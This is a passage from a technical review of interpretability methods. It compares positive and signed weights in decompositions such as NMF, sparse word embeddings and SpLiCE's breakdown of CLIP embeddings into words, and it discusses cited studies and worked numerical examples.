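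$$H_{a\mu} \leftarrow H_{a\mu}\sum_i W_{ia}\frac{V_{i\mu}}{(WH)_{i\mu}} \qquad W_{ia} \leftarrow W_{ia}\sum_\mu \frac{V_{i\mu}}{(WH)_{i\mu}}H_{a\mu} \qquad W_{ia} \leftarrow \frac{W_{ia}}{\sum_j W_{ja}}$$

The fraction is the true pixel value divided by the rebuilt one. If the rebuilt face has half the correct value at every pixel that an atom covers, the fraction is 2 at each of those pixels and the atom's weight in that face doubles. The last update rescales each atom so that its entries add up to one. All the updates multiply or divide by non-negative numbers, so no weight or atom entry can become negative. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, proved for two such multiplicative algorithms that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next.

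Lee and Seung compared the result with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for directions at right angles and allows positive and negative values in both the atoms and the weights. The PCA atoms looked like distorted whole faces, while the NMF atoms looked like mouths, noses and other parts of a face, in several versions and positions. Lee and Seung argued that PCA can add too much in one place and remove the excess with another component, so a single component doesn't have to look like anything. They obtained similar results with text. From 30,991 encyclopaedia articles, NMF learned 200 groups of words, and it rebuilt the article on the US Constitution mainly from a group with "supreme" and "court" and a group with "president" and "congress".

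Atoms that look like parts may not be the parts the data was made from. Suppose a collection has two images of two pixels each, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both are positive sums of the single pixels (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the images could also be the parts themselves, so NMF could return either pair. If we add the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the collection, the single pixels become the only possible parts, up to scale, because no wider cone fits into the positive quadrant. Donoho and Stodden showed in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003) that the ambiguity always arises when every pixel of every image is above zero.

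Donoho and Stodden also proved that the parts are unique, up to order and scale, under three conditions. Each image must be a positive sum of non-negative parts, which can take different positions. Every part in every position must have a pixel that is nonzero only for that part in that position. The collection must contain all combinations of positions. They tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's program found all 16 limb positions, but several included a faint copy of the torso. The torso appears in every drawing, which breaks the conditions.

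Photographs of real people hardly meet these conditions, since no collection shows every nose with every mouth. Lee and Seung didn't claim that non-negativity is enough to find parts in every dataset, and they expected the method to have trouble with objects seen from very different angles.

### Word vectors and the intruding word

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) brought positive weights to word vectors in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. They argued that it would be inefficient for people to remember everything a thing is not, such as the fact that dogs don't have wheels. When psychologists ask people to describe a concrete concept, their combined answers usually contain only about 10 to 20 properties. Murphy and colleagues concluded that a plausible word vector should store only a few facts about each word, all of them positive.

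They started from vectors with 2,000 entries for 35,560 words, which they had computed from word counts in a large collection of web pages. They then solved

$$\min_{A,\,D}\ \sum_i \Big(\lVert X_i - A_i D\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A_i\rVert_1\Big), \qquad A_{ij} \geq 0,\quad \lVert D_j\rVert \leq 1$$

Here $X_i$ is the original vector of word $i$, the rows of $D$ are learned atoms, and $A_i$ is the word's new code. The second term is $\lambda = 0.05$ times the sum of the weights in the code, and it pushes many weights to exactly zero. Without the limit on the atoms' length, making the atoms longer and the weights smaller could avoid this penalty. Unlike NMF, this method allows negative entries in the atoms.

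Murphy and colleagues tested whether each entry of the code means anything to people. They took the five words with the highest weights on an entry and added an intruder, a word from the bottom half of that entry's ranking that scores highly on some other entry. In one set, the intruder was "quickly" and the other words were "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet". Three online workers tried to pick out the intruder in each set, and the majority answer was used. A random guess would be right one time in six.

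People found the intruder in 92.33% of the sets when the non-negative codes had 300 entries, compared with 46.33% for vectors of the same size from singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. Both methods did worse with 50 and with 1,000 entries, but the non-negative codes always scored at least 72%, well above SVD's best of 46.33%. The codes also predicted human similarity judgements and brain activity as well as SVD did at its best, but they needed at least 1,000 entries to do so. SVD needed only 200 to 300 for the similarity judgements.

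The difference in readability is large, but the two kinds of vector differ in more than sign. An SVD vector uses all 300 entries for every word, while the non-negative code uses about 29 on average. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement comes from having fewer weights.

### A classifier's class vector as a sum of concepts

The paper that Bhalla and colleagues quote is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. It replaced learned atoms with named concepts, as the CLIP methods later did. The last layer of an image classifier has a vector $w_k$ for each class and gives an image with activation $a$ the score $w_k \cdot a + b_k$. Zhou and colleagues wrote the class vector as

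$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r, \qquad s_i > 0$$

where each $q_i$ is the vector of a concept such as "sofa" and $r$ is whatever remains. They obtained the concept vectors by training a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and object parts in a collection of annotated images, and they scaled each vector to length 1.

The program chooses the concepts greedily. It tries every concept, keeps the one that leaves the smallest remainder, and then looks for the best one to add. Each time, it recalculates all the weights and keeps them positive. In an invented example, the class vector is (3, 2) and the concepts are "sofa" (1, 0), "wall" (0.8, 0.6) and "sky" (0, −1). On its own, "sofa" leaves a remainder of length 2. "Wall" with a weight of 3.6 leaves a remainder of length 0.2, so the program picks "wall" first. Adding "sofa" then gives an exact match with 3.33 "wall" and 0.33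 "sofa". With signed weights, 3 "sofa" minus 2 "sky" would also match exactly.

Once the class vector is a sum, so is the score:

$$w_k \cdot a + b_k = s_1\,(q_1 \cdot a) + \dots + s_n\,(q_n \cdot a) + r \cdot a + b_k$$

For one image of a living room, "wall" accounts for 24.8% of the score, "sofa" for 9.3% and "table" for 6.25%, while 40.2% has no label. The unlabelled share averaged 65.9% for the ResNet50 network on pictures of scenes. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the limited dictionary and to visual features that may match no human concept. Some of it could also come from requiring positive weights, because anything a class vector subtracts has to go into the unlabelled remainder unless some concept points the opposite way. They don't report how large the remainder is when negative weights are allowed.

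Zhou and colleagues give their reason for the restriction in half a sentence, which in their own copy of the paper says that "negations of concepts are not as understandable as positive concepts". Bhalla and colleagues quote it with "interpretable" in place of "understandable", which hardly changes the meaning, and say that Zhou and colleagues argued it. But Zhou and colleagues offer no argument, test or citation for it. Online workers did find their explanations more reasonable on average than those of three other methods, but none of the comparisons was between positive and signed weights.

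A concept with a positive weight can still lower an image's score. If the image's activation points away from "sofa", then $q \cdot a$ is negative, and so is the concept's contribution. The restriction only limits what the class vector contains.

### When weighted vectors cancel

Lee and Seung's argument requires both the weights and the atoms to be nonnegative. If a mouth has a positive weight in a face, no other atom can erase it, because no atom has negative pixels. CLIP's embeddings have negative entries, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. Atoms with positive weights can then cancel each other, as in the earlier "horse plus invoice" example.

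The squared length of a weighted sum shows when this happens:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 \lVert v_i\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Vectors cancel when some of the terms $c_i c_j (v_i \cdot v_j)$ are negative. If all the weights are positive and no two atoms have a negative dot product, none of these terms is negative, and the sum is at least as long as each weighted vector in it.

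Negative weights do the most damage with atoms that are nearly the same. Let $a = (1, 0)$ stand for "cat" and $b = (0.98, 0.199)$ for "kitten". Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.98. Then

$$5a - 4.9b = (5 - 4.802,\ -0.975) \approx (0.20,\ -0.98)$$

The result also has a length of about 1, so it doesn't look unusual. Its cosine is about 0.2 with "cat" and 0 with "kitten", so it resembles neither. Someone who reads the code "5 cat, −4.9 kitten" would still expect a vector closely related to cats. The weights are misleading because the two terms almost cancel.

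They are also fragile. Changing −4.9 to −4.5 turns the sum by about 22 degrees. With positive weights, changing 4.9 to 4.5 turns it by only about a quarter of a degree, and every positive sum of the two vectors stays within the 11.5-degree angle between them. A dictionary of words is full of near-synonyms, so this is a good reason to prefer positive weights there.

Cancellation isn't a reason to reject every negative weight, because subtracting half a unit of a concept at right angles to "cat" cancels nothing. A penalty on the total size of the weights also discourages cancellation, because "5 cat, −4.9 kitten" has a total of 9.9, while a word near (0.20, −0.98) would give about the same vector with a weight of about 1. Adding up the lengths of the weighted vectors and dividing by the length of their sum measures the cancellation in a particular code. This ratio is 1 if the vectors all point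 the same way, about 10 for "5 cat, −4.9 kitten", and about 2 for "horse plus invoice", even though the last has no negative weight.

### Contrasts and missing features

Murphy and colleagues' observation about dogs and wheels concerns how people describe things. It suggests that a list of present features will be easy to read, but a network need not store concepts in that form. CLIP's representations have at least some connection to how people describe things, because CLIP was trained on captions, and people mostly write captions about what a picture shows.

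Bhalla and colleagues add that few concepts have a clear opposite. "Night" may serve as the negative of "day", but it's hard to say what the negative of "tiger" would be. The argument is convincing for concepts like "tiger", because a weight of −0.5 could mean that the image lacks stripes, orange fur, or danger, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

Negative weights are easy to understand when two concepts are true opposites. Suppose a model represents "weather" as (1, 0), "hot weather" as (1, 1) and "cold weather" as (1, −1), so that the second entry is temperature. If the dictionary lacks "cold weather", we can still write it as 2 "weather" minus 1 "hot weather", but no positive sum of those two entries can reach it. Adding "cold weather" to the dictionary removes the need for a negative weight. However, one unit of "hot weather" plus one unit of "cold weather" then gives (2,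 0), which is twice "weather", because the temperatures cancel out. A positive code may therefore list both "hot weather" and "cold weather" for a day that is neither hot nor cold.

SpLiCE's dictionary includes antonyms for this reason, although Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for antonyms are not each other's negatives. Subtraction is also meaningful in word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and some sparse autoencoders allow negative values in their codes.

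Classifiers can also rely on something being absent. Imagine one that has to tell horses from zebras, with these scores:

| | Horse | Zebra | Horse minus zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | mane + 0.5 | mane + stripes | 0.5 − stripes |
| Second version | mane − stripes + 0.5 | mane | 0.5 − stripes |

In both versions, the classifier labels the animal a horse if it has few or no stripes. The natural explanation of "horse" is therefore "not striped", and an explanation that mentions only the mane omits the one feature that decides the classification. The two versions also give identical probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, as they do in CLIP's formula for matching images with captions. Yet only the second version has a negative weight. Whether a class vector contains a negative concept can thus depend on a choice that doesn't affect the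 classifier's predictions. To explain why the classifier chose one class over another, we'd have to decompose the difference between their vectors, which is hard to do without negative weights.

It is less clear how often real classifiers work by elimination. Ozdemir (2026) tested explanations for CLIP by assigning each bird species one positive and one negative concept and checking whether heatmaps for the concepts fell on the right parts of the image. This doesn't show that CLIP identifies a bird by ruling out others.

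### Is it the sign or the sparsity?

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, come closest to separating the effect of sparsity from that of positive weights. They converted four kinds of existing word vectors into longer codes in which more than 90% of the weights are zero and the rest can be positive or negative. Three judges then tried to pick the word that didn't belong from sets of five. Their average accuracy was 57% on 100 sets made from the original vectors and 71% on 100 sets made from the sparse codes.

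The codes became easier to read without any restriction on sign, so at least part of the improvement that Murphy and colleagues found probably comes from sparsity. We can't subtract one result from the other to find how much positivity contributed, because the studies used different word vectors and different numbers of words per set. Faruqui and colleagues also computed non-negative codes but didn't show them to the judges.

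In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared NMF with PCA and k-means clustering as ways to split the activations of image classifiers into concepts. They illustrated each concept with sample images. Participants then saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each of the 157 participants saw only one method, one classifier and one image collection.

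| Classifier and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was clearly better than PCA in all three rows, but its advantage over k-means was statistically significant only in the second. PCA reproduced the classifiers' predictions most accurately, so the most readable concepts were not the most faithful. The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of how well they understood the concepts. In the first row, those who saw PCA's concepts were as confident as those who saw NMF's but were right only about half as often.

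These results fit the case for positive weights, but they don't separate the effect of the sign from other differences between the methods. K-means assigns each activation to a single cluster, which amounts to one positive weight and is as sparse as a code can be, so both methods that did well are non-negative. PCA also forces its directions to be at right angles and measures them from the average activation instead of from zero. Zhang and colleagues illustrated each concept with the images that score highest on it, so participants never saw images from the negative end of a PCA direction. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports that NMF and k-means give stable concepts, while PCA's are highly unstable.

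The activations in Zhang and colleagues' study also had no negative entries, because the classifiers replace negative numbers with zero. The concepts that NMF finds in these activations only add, as in Lee and Seung's faces. CLIP's embeddings do have negative entries, so the same isn't true of them.

To isolate the effect of sign, an experiment would have to use one dictionary and give every code the same number of non-zero weights. Two groups of people would try to predict something about the model, one from signed codes and the other from positive codes. The experiment would also have to report how accurately each kind of code rebuilds the original vectors, since signed codes have more freedom to fit them. None of the four human studies, by Murphy, Zhou, Faruqui, Zhang and their colleagues, made this comparison.

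## How SpLiCE writes CLIP image embeddings as positive sums of words

SpLiCE usually describes an image with 5 to 20 words and short phrases, each with a positive weight. For photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the main ones are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

Unlike Conceptor, SpLiCE adds vectors in the joint space, where each atom is the text encoder's final output for a word or phrase. No non-linear layers follow the sum, so SpLiCE tests more directly whether CLIP's concepts combine by addition.

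### The dictionary

Bhalla and colleagues built the dictionary from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They kept the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party". They removed near-duplicates so that no two atoms have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped phrases whose vector was close to the average of their two words' vectors.

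SpLiCE uses the same dictionary for every task, but some concepts are missing from it. Many classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are animals that one or two common words can't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the dictionary made classification much more accurate.

### Why image and text vectors need centring

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate cones, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues measured it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two random images and between two random captions, but near zero between a random image and a random caption. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports a distance of 0.82 between the average image vector and the average text vector, which is large for vectors of length 1.

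The cause is disputed. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes one account in which untrained encoders already produce separate narrow cones that training fails to merge, and another in which experiments rule out this starting point as the cause. The scale factor $s$ in CLIP's loss also seems to matter. When *Cross the Gap* fine-tuned CLIP with $s = 1$, the distance fell to 0.007, but with $s = 100$, CLIP's cap, it was 0.88.

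A small example shows why the gap is a problem for positive sums. These invented vectors have one entry for being an image, one for being text, and one for each animal:

| | Image | Text | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dog photo | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "cat" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every positive sum of the two words has a positive text entry and an image entry of zero, so its cosine with the cat photo can't exceed 0.64. A signed sum reaches 0.69 by subtracting some "dog". This helps mainly because it cancels part of the text entry, so the negative weight carries very little information about dogs.

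SpLiCE removes this obstacle by subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector. In the example, both the cat photo and "cat" become (0, 0, 0.4, −0.4). Bhalla and colleagues estimate the image average on COCO and the word average on the dictionary, then scale all the centred vectors back to length 1. When they left out the centring, classification, reconstruction and agreement with captions all got worse.

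Centring also weakens the positivity constraint. Centred words always add up to zero, so in the example "dog" is now the exact opposite of "cat". The 15,000 atoms also add up to zero before they are rescaled. They almost certainly span the 512 dimensions, and if they do, every vector has infinitely many positive codes, as in the "horse plus invoice" example, so positivity alone doesn't rule out any vector.

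After centring, a code describes how an image differs from the average COCO photograph. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average itself and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". They conclude that centring removes little beyond the fact that the input is an image.

They also report that the average cosine between images and captions is zero after centring. This follows almost automatically from subtracting the averages, and it doesn't show that the two groups overlap. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that the groups remain well separated when only their averages match. They trained networks that learn their own atoms from CLIP vectors, and some of these atoms responded only to images or only to text. One image-only atom responded to poor cropping. Removing all the image-only and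 text-only atoms merged the groups. By their measure, recall in image-text search then fell by 0.018 for the smaller OpenCLIP model but by 0.125 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the removed atoms were not always irrelevant.

### Finding the weights

Let $C$ be the matrix of centred atoms, $z$ the centred image vector and $w$ the code. Bhalla and colleagues would like the code with the fewest words whose sum has a cosine of at least $1 - \epsilon$ with $z$. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they use the lasso, which penalises the total weight instead of the number of words:

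$$\min_{w \geq 0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

For a dictionary with a single atom $c$, the solution is $w = \max(0,\ c \cdot z - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, an atom whose cosine with the image is 0.6 gets a weight of 0.35, and one with a cosine below 0.25 gets zero. With many atoms, each atom's weight depends on the part of $z$ that the other atoms don't account for.

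To rebuild the image vector, SpLiCE adds the image average back and scales the result to length 1:

$$\hat{z}^{\text{img}} = \frac{Cw + \mu_{\text{img}}}{\lVert Cw + \mu_{\text{img}}\rVert}$$

Bhalla and colleagues say they scale $Cw$ to length 1 before adding the average, but their formula omits this scaling. The scaling matters because the penalty shrinks $Cw$. In the one-atom example, the best fit has length 0.6 but the lasso returns 0.35, so without rescaling the average image gets too much weight.

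### When a short positive sum exists

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions under which an image vector is a sparse, positive sum of text vectors. They assume every image and caption comes from a list $\omega$ of non-negative amounts, one for each concept, plus details $\epsilon$ with no semantic content, such as lighting or the choice between two synonyms.

1. Only a few entries of $\omega$ are non-zero.
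2. CLIP's vectors depend on $\omega$ and not on $\epsilon$.
3. CLIP's vectors are linear in $\omega$.
4. An image and a text with the same $\omega$ have the same vector.

The proof is short. Let $f(\omega)$ be the vector of an image with concept amounts $\omega$, which is well defined because $\epsilon$ has no effect. Let $e_i$ stand for one unit of concept $i$ and nothing else. Linearity gives

$$f(\omega) = f\Big(\sum_i \omega_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i \omega_i\, f(e_i)$$

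The vector of an image with two units of "cat" and one of "sofa" is therefore twice the cat vector plus the sofa vector. The encoders agree, so text vectors can replace the image vectors $f(e_i)$. The code is then $\omega$, which is sparse and has no negative entries. The proof also uses a fifth condition, not listed in the main text, that each concept's text vector is the vector of a single word.

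Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. Linearity can't hold exactly, because doubling all the amounts would have to double the vector, and CLIP's vectors all have length 1. The proof also shows only that a short code exists, so the lasso could return a different code whose words have nothing to do with $\omega$.

### The concatenation test

To check linearity, Bhalla and colleagues placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank picture and another in the bottom right quarter. They looked for the weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ that bring $w_a z_a + w_b z_b$ closest to the vector of the combined picture. They did the same for text by joining two captions.

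| Inputs | First weight | Second weight | Cosine with the true vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| COCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The weights are close to 0.5, so they conclude that the combined vector is roughly the average of its parts. But an exact average, scaled to length 1, would have higher weights. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, their average has a length of 0.81, and scaling it to length 1 raises the weights to 0.62. The measured weights are lower because part of the combined vector lies outside the plane of the other two.

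The cosines are therefore more informative than the weights. If the combined picture were unrelated to its parts, and all three vectors had cosines of 0.3 with one another, the best weighted sum of the parts would have a cosine of about 0.37 with the combined picture. The actual value of 0.76 is far higher, so the parts do contribute in a roughly additive way. But the sum still leaves 42% of the squared length unexplained, compared with 23% for captions. The test covers only whole scenes placed side by side, so it doesn't show whether a sum can record which colour belongs to which object.

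### How accurate the rebuilt vectors are

CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's vector with the text vectors of prompts such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the class with the highest cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues repeated this with image vectors rebuilt from 20 to 35 concepts. Two later papers also tested SpLiCE, with much worse results. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) used ViT-B/32, and *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) used RN50.

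| Model and year of test | Images | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 2024 | Caltech101, objects | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 2024 | SUN397, scenes | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 2024 | STL10, objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 2024 | VOC 2007, objects | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| CLIP RN50, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.30 |
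| CLIP RN50, 2026 | CIFAR-100, objects | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| CLIP RN50, 2026 | Places365, scenes | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| CLIP RN50, 2026 | CUB, bird species | 0.47 | 0.07 |

The RN50 rows give the harmonic mean of the accuracies on two groups of classes, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. Overall, SpLiCE does well on broad categories and badly on fine distinctions. The result for birds is consistent with the gaps in the dictionary, since few species names are among the most common words in captions. SpLiCE is also worse than CLIP at finding images by caption and captions by image. In Peirone and colleagues' test on Flickr30k, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 67% of images, and SpLiCE for 36%.

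Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet when it used 512 concepts. But in 512 dimensions, any vector that can be written as a positive sum of dictionary words can be written with at most 512 of them, so this result isn't evidence for SpLiCE's words.

### Removing glasses from a face

If the words in a code carry the information they name, deleting a word should remove that information and leave the rest. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, by setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 at detecting glasses and from 0.97 to 0.96 at classifying gender. With trained linear classifiers, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender.

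This is better evidence than a plausible list of words, because it shows that the weights have specific effects. Random guessing would give 0.5, so some information about glasses may remain in other words. The edit also acts on the rebuilt vector, and CLIP's original vector could hold information about glasses that is missing from the code.

The codes can also reveal problems in a dataset. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" in CIFAR100, and a manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women who were partially undressed or wearing bikinis or underwear. In another dataset, where land birds mostly appear against land backgrounds, removing words such as "forest" and "bamboo" raised a classifier's accuracy on water birds on land from 0.48 to 0.60.

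In the user study, participants saw 20 ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly, each with the top six concepts from two methods, and rated the concepts from 1 to 5. SpLiCE scored significantly higher than both competing methods for relevance to the image and for informativeness. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim a significant advantage on the third question, relevance to the model's prediction, which comes closest to measuring faithfulness. The competing methods also differed from SpLiCE in their dictionaries and training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of positive weights.

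### What changes when weights can be negative

Bhalla and colleagues tested the effect of requiring positive weights separately, though without human judges, by keeping the same dictionary and allowing negative weights. The rebuilt vectors became slightly more similar to the originals, but the words matched human captions less well.

The measure of agreement was the Hausdorff distance between the CLIP vectors of the words in the code and those of the words in the captions. This distance is large if any word in one set has no close neighbour in the other. It includes every word with a non-zero weight, positive or negative. Suppose the code for a picture of a beach contains −0.2 "kitchen". The negative weight is correct in the sense that there's no kitchen, but the word counts as an error because no caption of a beach mentions one.

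Bhalla and colleagues also explain the result by noting that words with negative weights often name things that aren't in the image. The experiment therefore shows that signed codes make poor captions and that positive codes are better for listing what is in a picture. It doesn't show that the negative weights are meaningless or misleading. Testing that would require checking whether the things those words name are absent from the image, and whether their absence affects CLIP's embedding.

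Allowing negative weights improved reconstruction only slightly. This is expected after centring, because positive sums can then reach every vector and the constraint only affects how many words they need.

### Antonyms and "not"

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether a negative amount of a word could stand for its opposite. They compared the text vectors of 71 pairs of antonyms from MIT States, a dataset of objects in different states. Then they compared each word in the dictionary with the same word preceded by "not".

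| Average cosine | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Word and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Word and "not" plus the word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. The second column is the fairer comparison, because the component that all text vectors share inflates the values before centring. In that column, antonyms are almost at right angles, and "not tiger" still points in roughly the same direction as "tiger". A weight of −1 on "tiger" therefore can't mean "not tiger", because it gives a vector whose cosine with "not tiger" is −0.61.

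These averages don't rule out a direction for the contrast between antonyms. Any two vectors of length 1 can be written as $m + d$ and $m - d$, where $m$ is their average and $d$ is half their difference. The squared length of $d$ is $(1 - \cos)/2$, which is 0.43 for antonyms after centring. "Hot" and "cold" could share a large component for temperature and still differ along a clear hot-cold direction. Testing this would require comparing the differences across many antonym pairs. For "not", the squared length of $d$ is only 0.19, so adding the word changes the vector little.

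CLIP handles "not" poorly in general. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model chooses the correct description of an image from four options. On photographs from VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option described what was in the image, but only 3% when it described what was not in the image.

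Guessing would give 25%, so 3% is a systematic error, the kind a model would make if it ignored "not". Given a photograph of a dog, such a model would score the false caption "This image does not include a dog" above the true caption "This image does not include a cat", because the photograph shows a dog and no cat. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that the vectors of "X" and "not X" captions overlap in CLIP, whereas a model trained only on text keeps them apart. Larger and newer models of the same type did no better.

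Training data is part of the reason. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of the captions used in pretraining contain a negation. Fine-tuning CLIP on captions with negations raised its accuracy on COCO's multiple-choice questions from 39% to 47%, while fine-tuning on the same images without the added negations lowered it to 35%. Combining the negated captions with multiple-choice training raised it to 54%. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that more data won't be enough, because the problem also lies in how these models define and compare image-text relationships. The contrastive loss does seem badly suited to a caption like "no dog", because it counts only one image in a batch as correct even though the caption is true of most of them.

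The cosines for "not" therefore reflect a weakness of the text encoder. They are little evidence of whether subtraction works, because subtracting the vector for "dog" is arithmetic on the encoder's output and doesn't involve the word "not". The NegBench results give some indirect support to positive codes, because a model that has hardly learned to describe absence may encode few absences.

### What the missing part contains

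SpLiCE's rebuilt vectors are not very close to the originals. The dictionary of words often did no better than 15,000 random directions by cosine similarity, although it was much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues believe the missing part is non-semantic "noise", which would violate the condition that CLIP captures only concepts.

They don't establish this. A direct test would subtract the rebuilt vector from the original and check whether the remainder still predicts classes or captions, but they don't report one. Their results suggest that some of the remainder is semantic. Adding class names to the dictionary improved ImageNet accuracy, so the remainder had included information about species. The large losses in the 2026 tests also suggest this.

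Some of it is probably non-semantic. The image-only atoms that Dhimoïla and colleagues found, such as the one for poor cropping, are the kind of thing Bhalla and colleagues mean by this, and centring doesn't remove them all. Another source of error, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, is that any fixed vocabulary loses information if it doesn't match the concepts the model uses.

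The comparison with random directions counts against the strongest reading of SpLiCE, that image vectors are short positive sums of word vectors. If they were, the words should rebuild them much better than random directions do. The results fit the weaker claim that words capture many of the directions that distinguish common categories.

### How stable the words are

When two words are similar, small changes in their cosines with an image can greatly change their lasso weights. Suppose "cat" and "kitten" have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and cosines of 0.60 and 0.58 with an image. With $\lambda = 0.25$, their weights are 0.28 and 0.08. Swapping their cosines with the image changes each cosine by only 0.02, but it also swaps the weights.

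This makes it hard to compare codes over time. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) applied SpLiCE to text prompts before and after the prompts were tuned for a classification task. On average, only 1.6 of the top ten words remained in the top ten after tuning. For a class of satellite images called "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" were replaced by "defend" and "baseman". Kamiya and colleagues caution that some of these changes may come from the decomposition rather than the prompts. They also stress that the weights are fitted to CLIP's embeddings afterwards and are not activations inside CLIP.

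Their targets were text vectors, so the modality gap did not affect the result. Even so, they needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98 in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and they acknowledge that this is not a concise explanation.

### Later methods

Peirone and colleagues' method, GRACE, keeps the positive weights but does not aim to rebuild each image vector exactly. It takes the cosine between the image and every word, multiplies it by a learned factor between 0 and 1, and converts the results into positive weights that add up to one. A learned rotation then moves the weighted sum of word vectors towards the image vectors without changing the angles between the words. In training, each rebuilt vector has to be closer to its own original than to the vectors of other images, and the cosines between images have to stay the same.

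GRACE reaches 48% on ImageNet, compared with SpLiCE's 43% and CLIP's 62%. Its weights also match human judgements of video similarity better, with a rank correlation of 0.56 against 0.51. Some of its words are still odd. For example, "Tokyo" is the strongest concept for rickshaws, and "casio g" appears for oscilloscopes.

EZPC, the method of Ozdemir and colleagues, comes much closer to CLIP's scores than SpLiCE does. In the same test, EZPC scored 0.48 on ImageNet and 0.47 on birds, while SpLiCE scored 0.30 and 0.07. EZPC learns a direction for each concept, starting from the concept's text vector, and trains on 80% of the classes in each dataset. To score a class, it multiplies the image's value for each concept by the class's value and adds up the products. It drops the positivity constraint, so both values can be negative, and a concept that both the image and the class lack can raise the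 score.

Zhao and colleagues start from image vectors rather than words. They use SVD to find the main directions in a set of these vectors, then rotate the directions so that each image has a few large weights and many near zero. They also showed that ImageNet vectors are concentrated along certain directions far more than expected by chance, which isn't true of the vectors CLIP gives to images of random noise. That supports the idea that concepts correspond to directions. But the rotation determines each direction only up to its sign, so the method can't identify which end stands for the presence of a concept and which for its absence.

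## Sparse autoencoders with positive and with signed codes

Conceptor and SpLiCE choose from vectors that already have names. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own atoms from a model's activations, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. Most SAEs allow only weights of zero or more. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that this restriction splits concepts that belong together, and proposes an SAE with weights of either sign.

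### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

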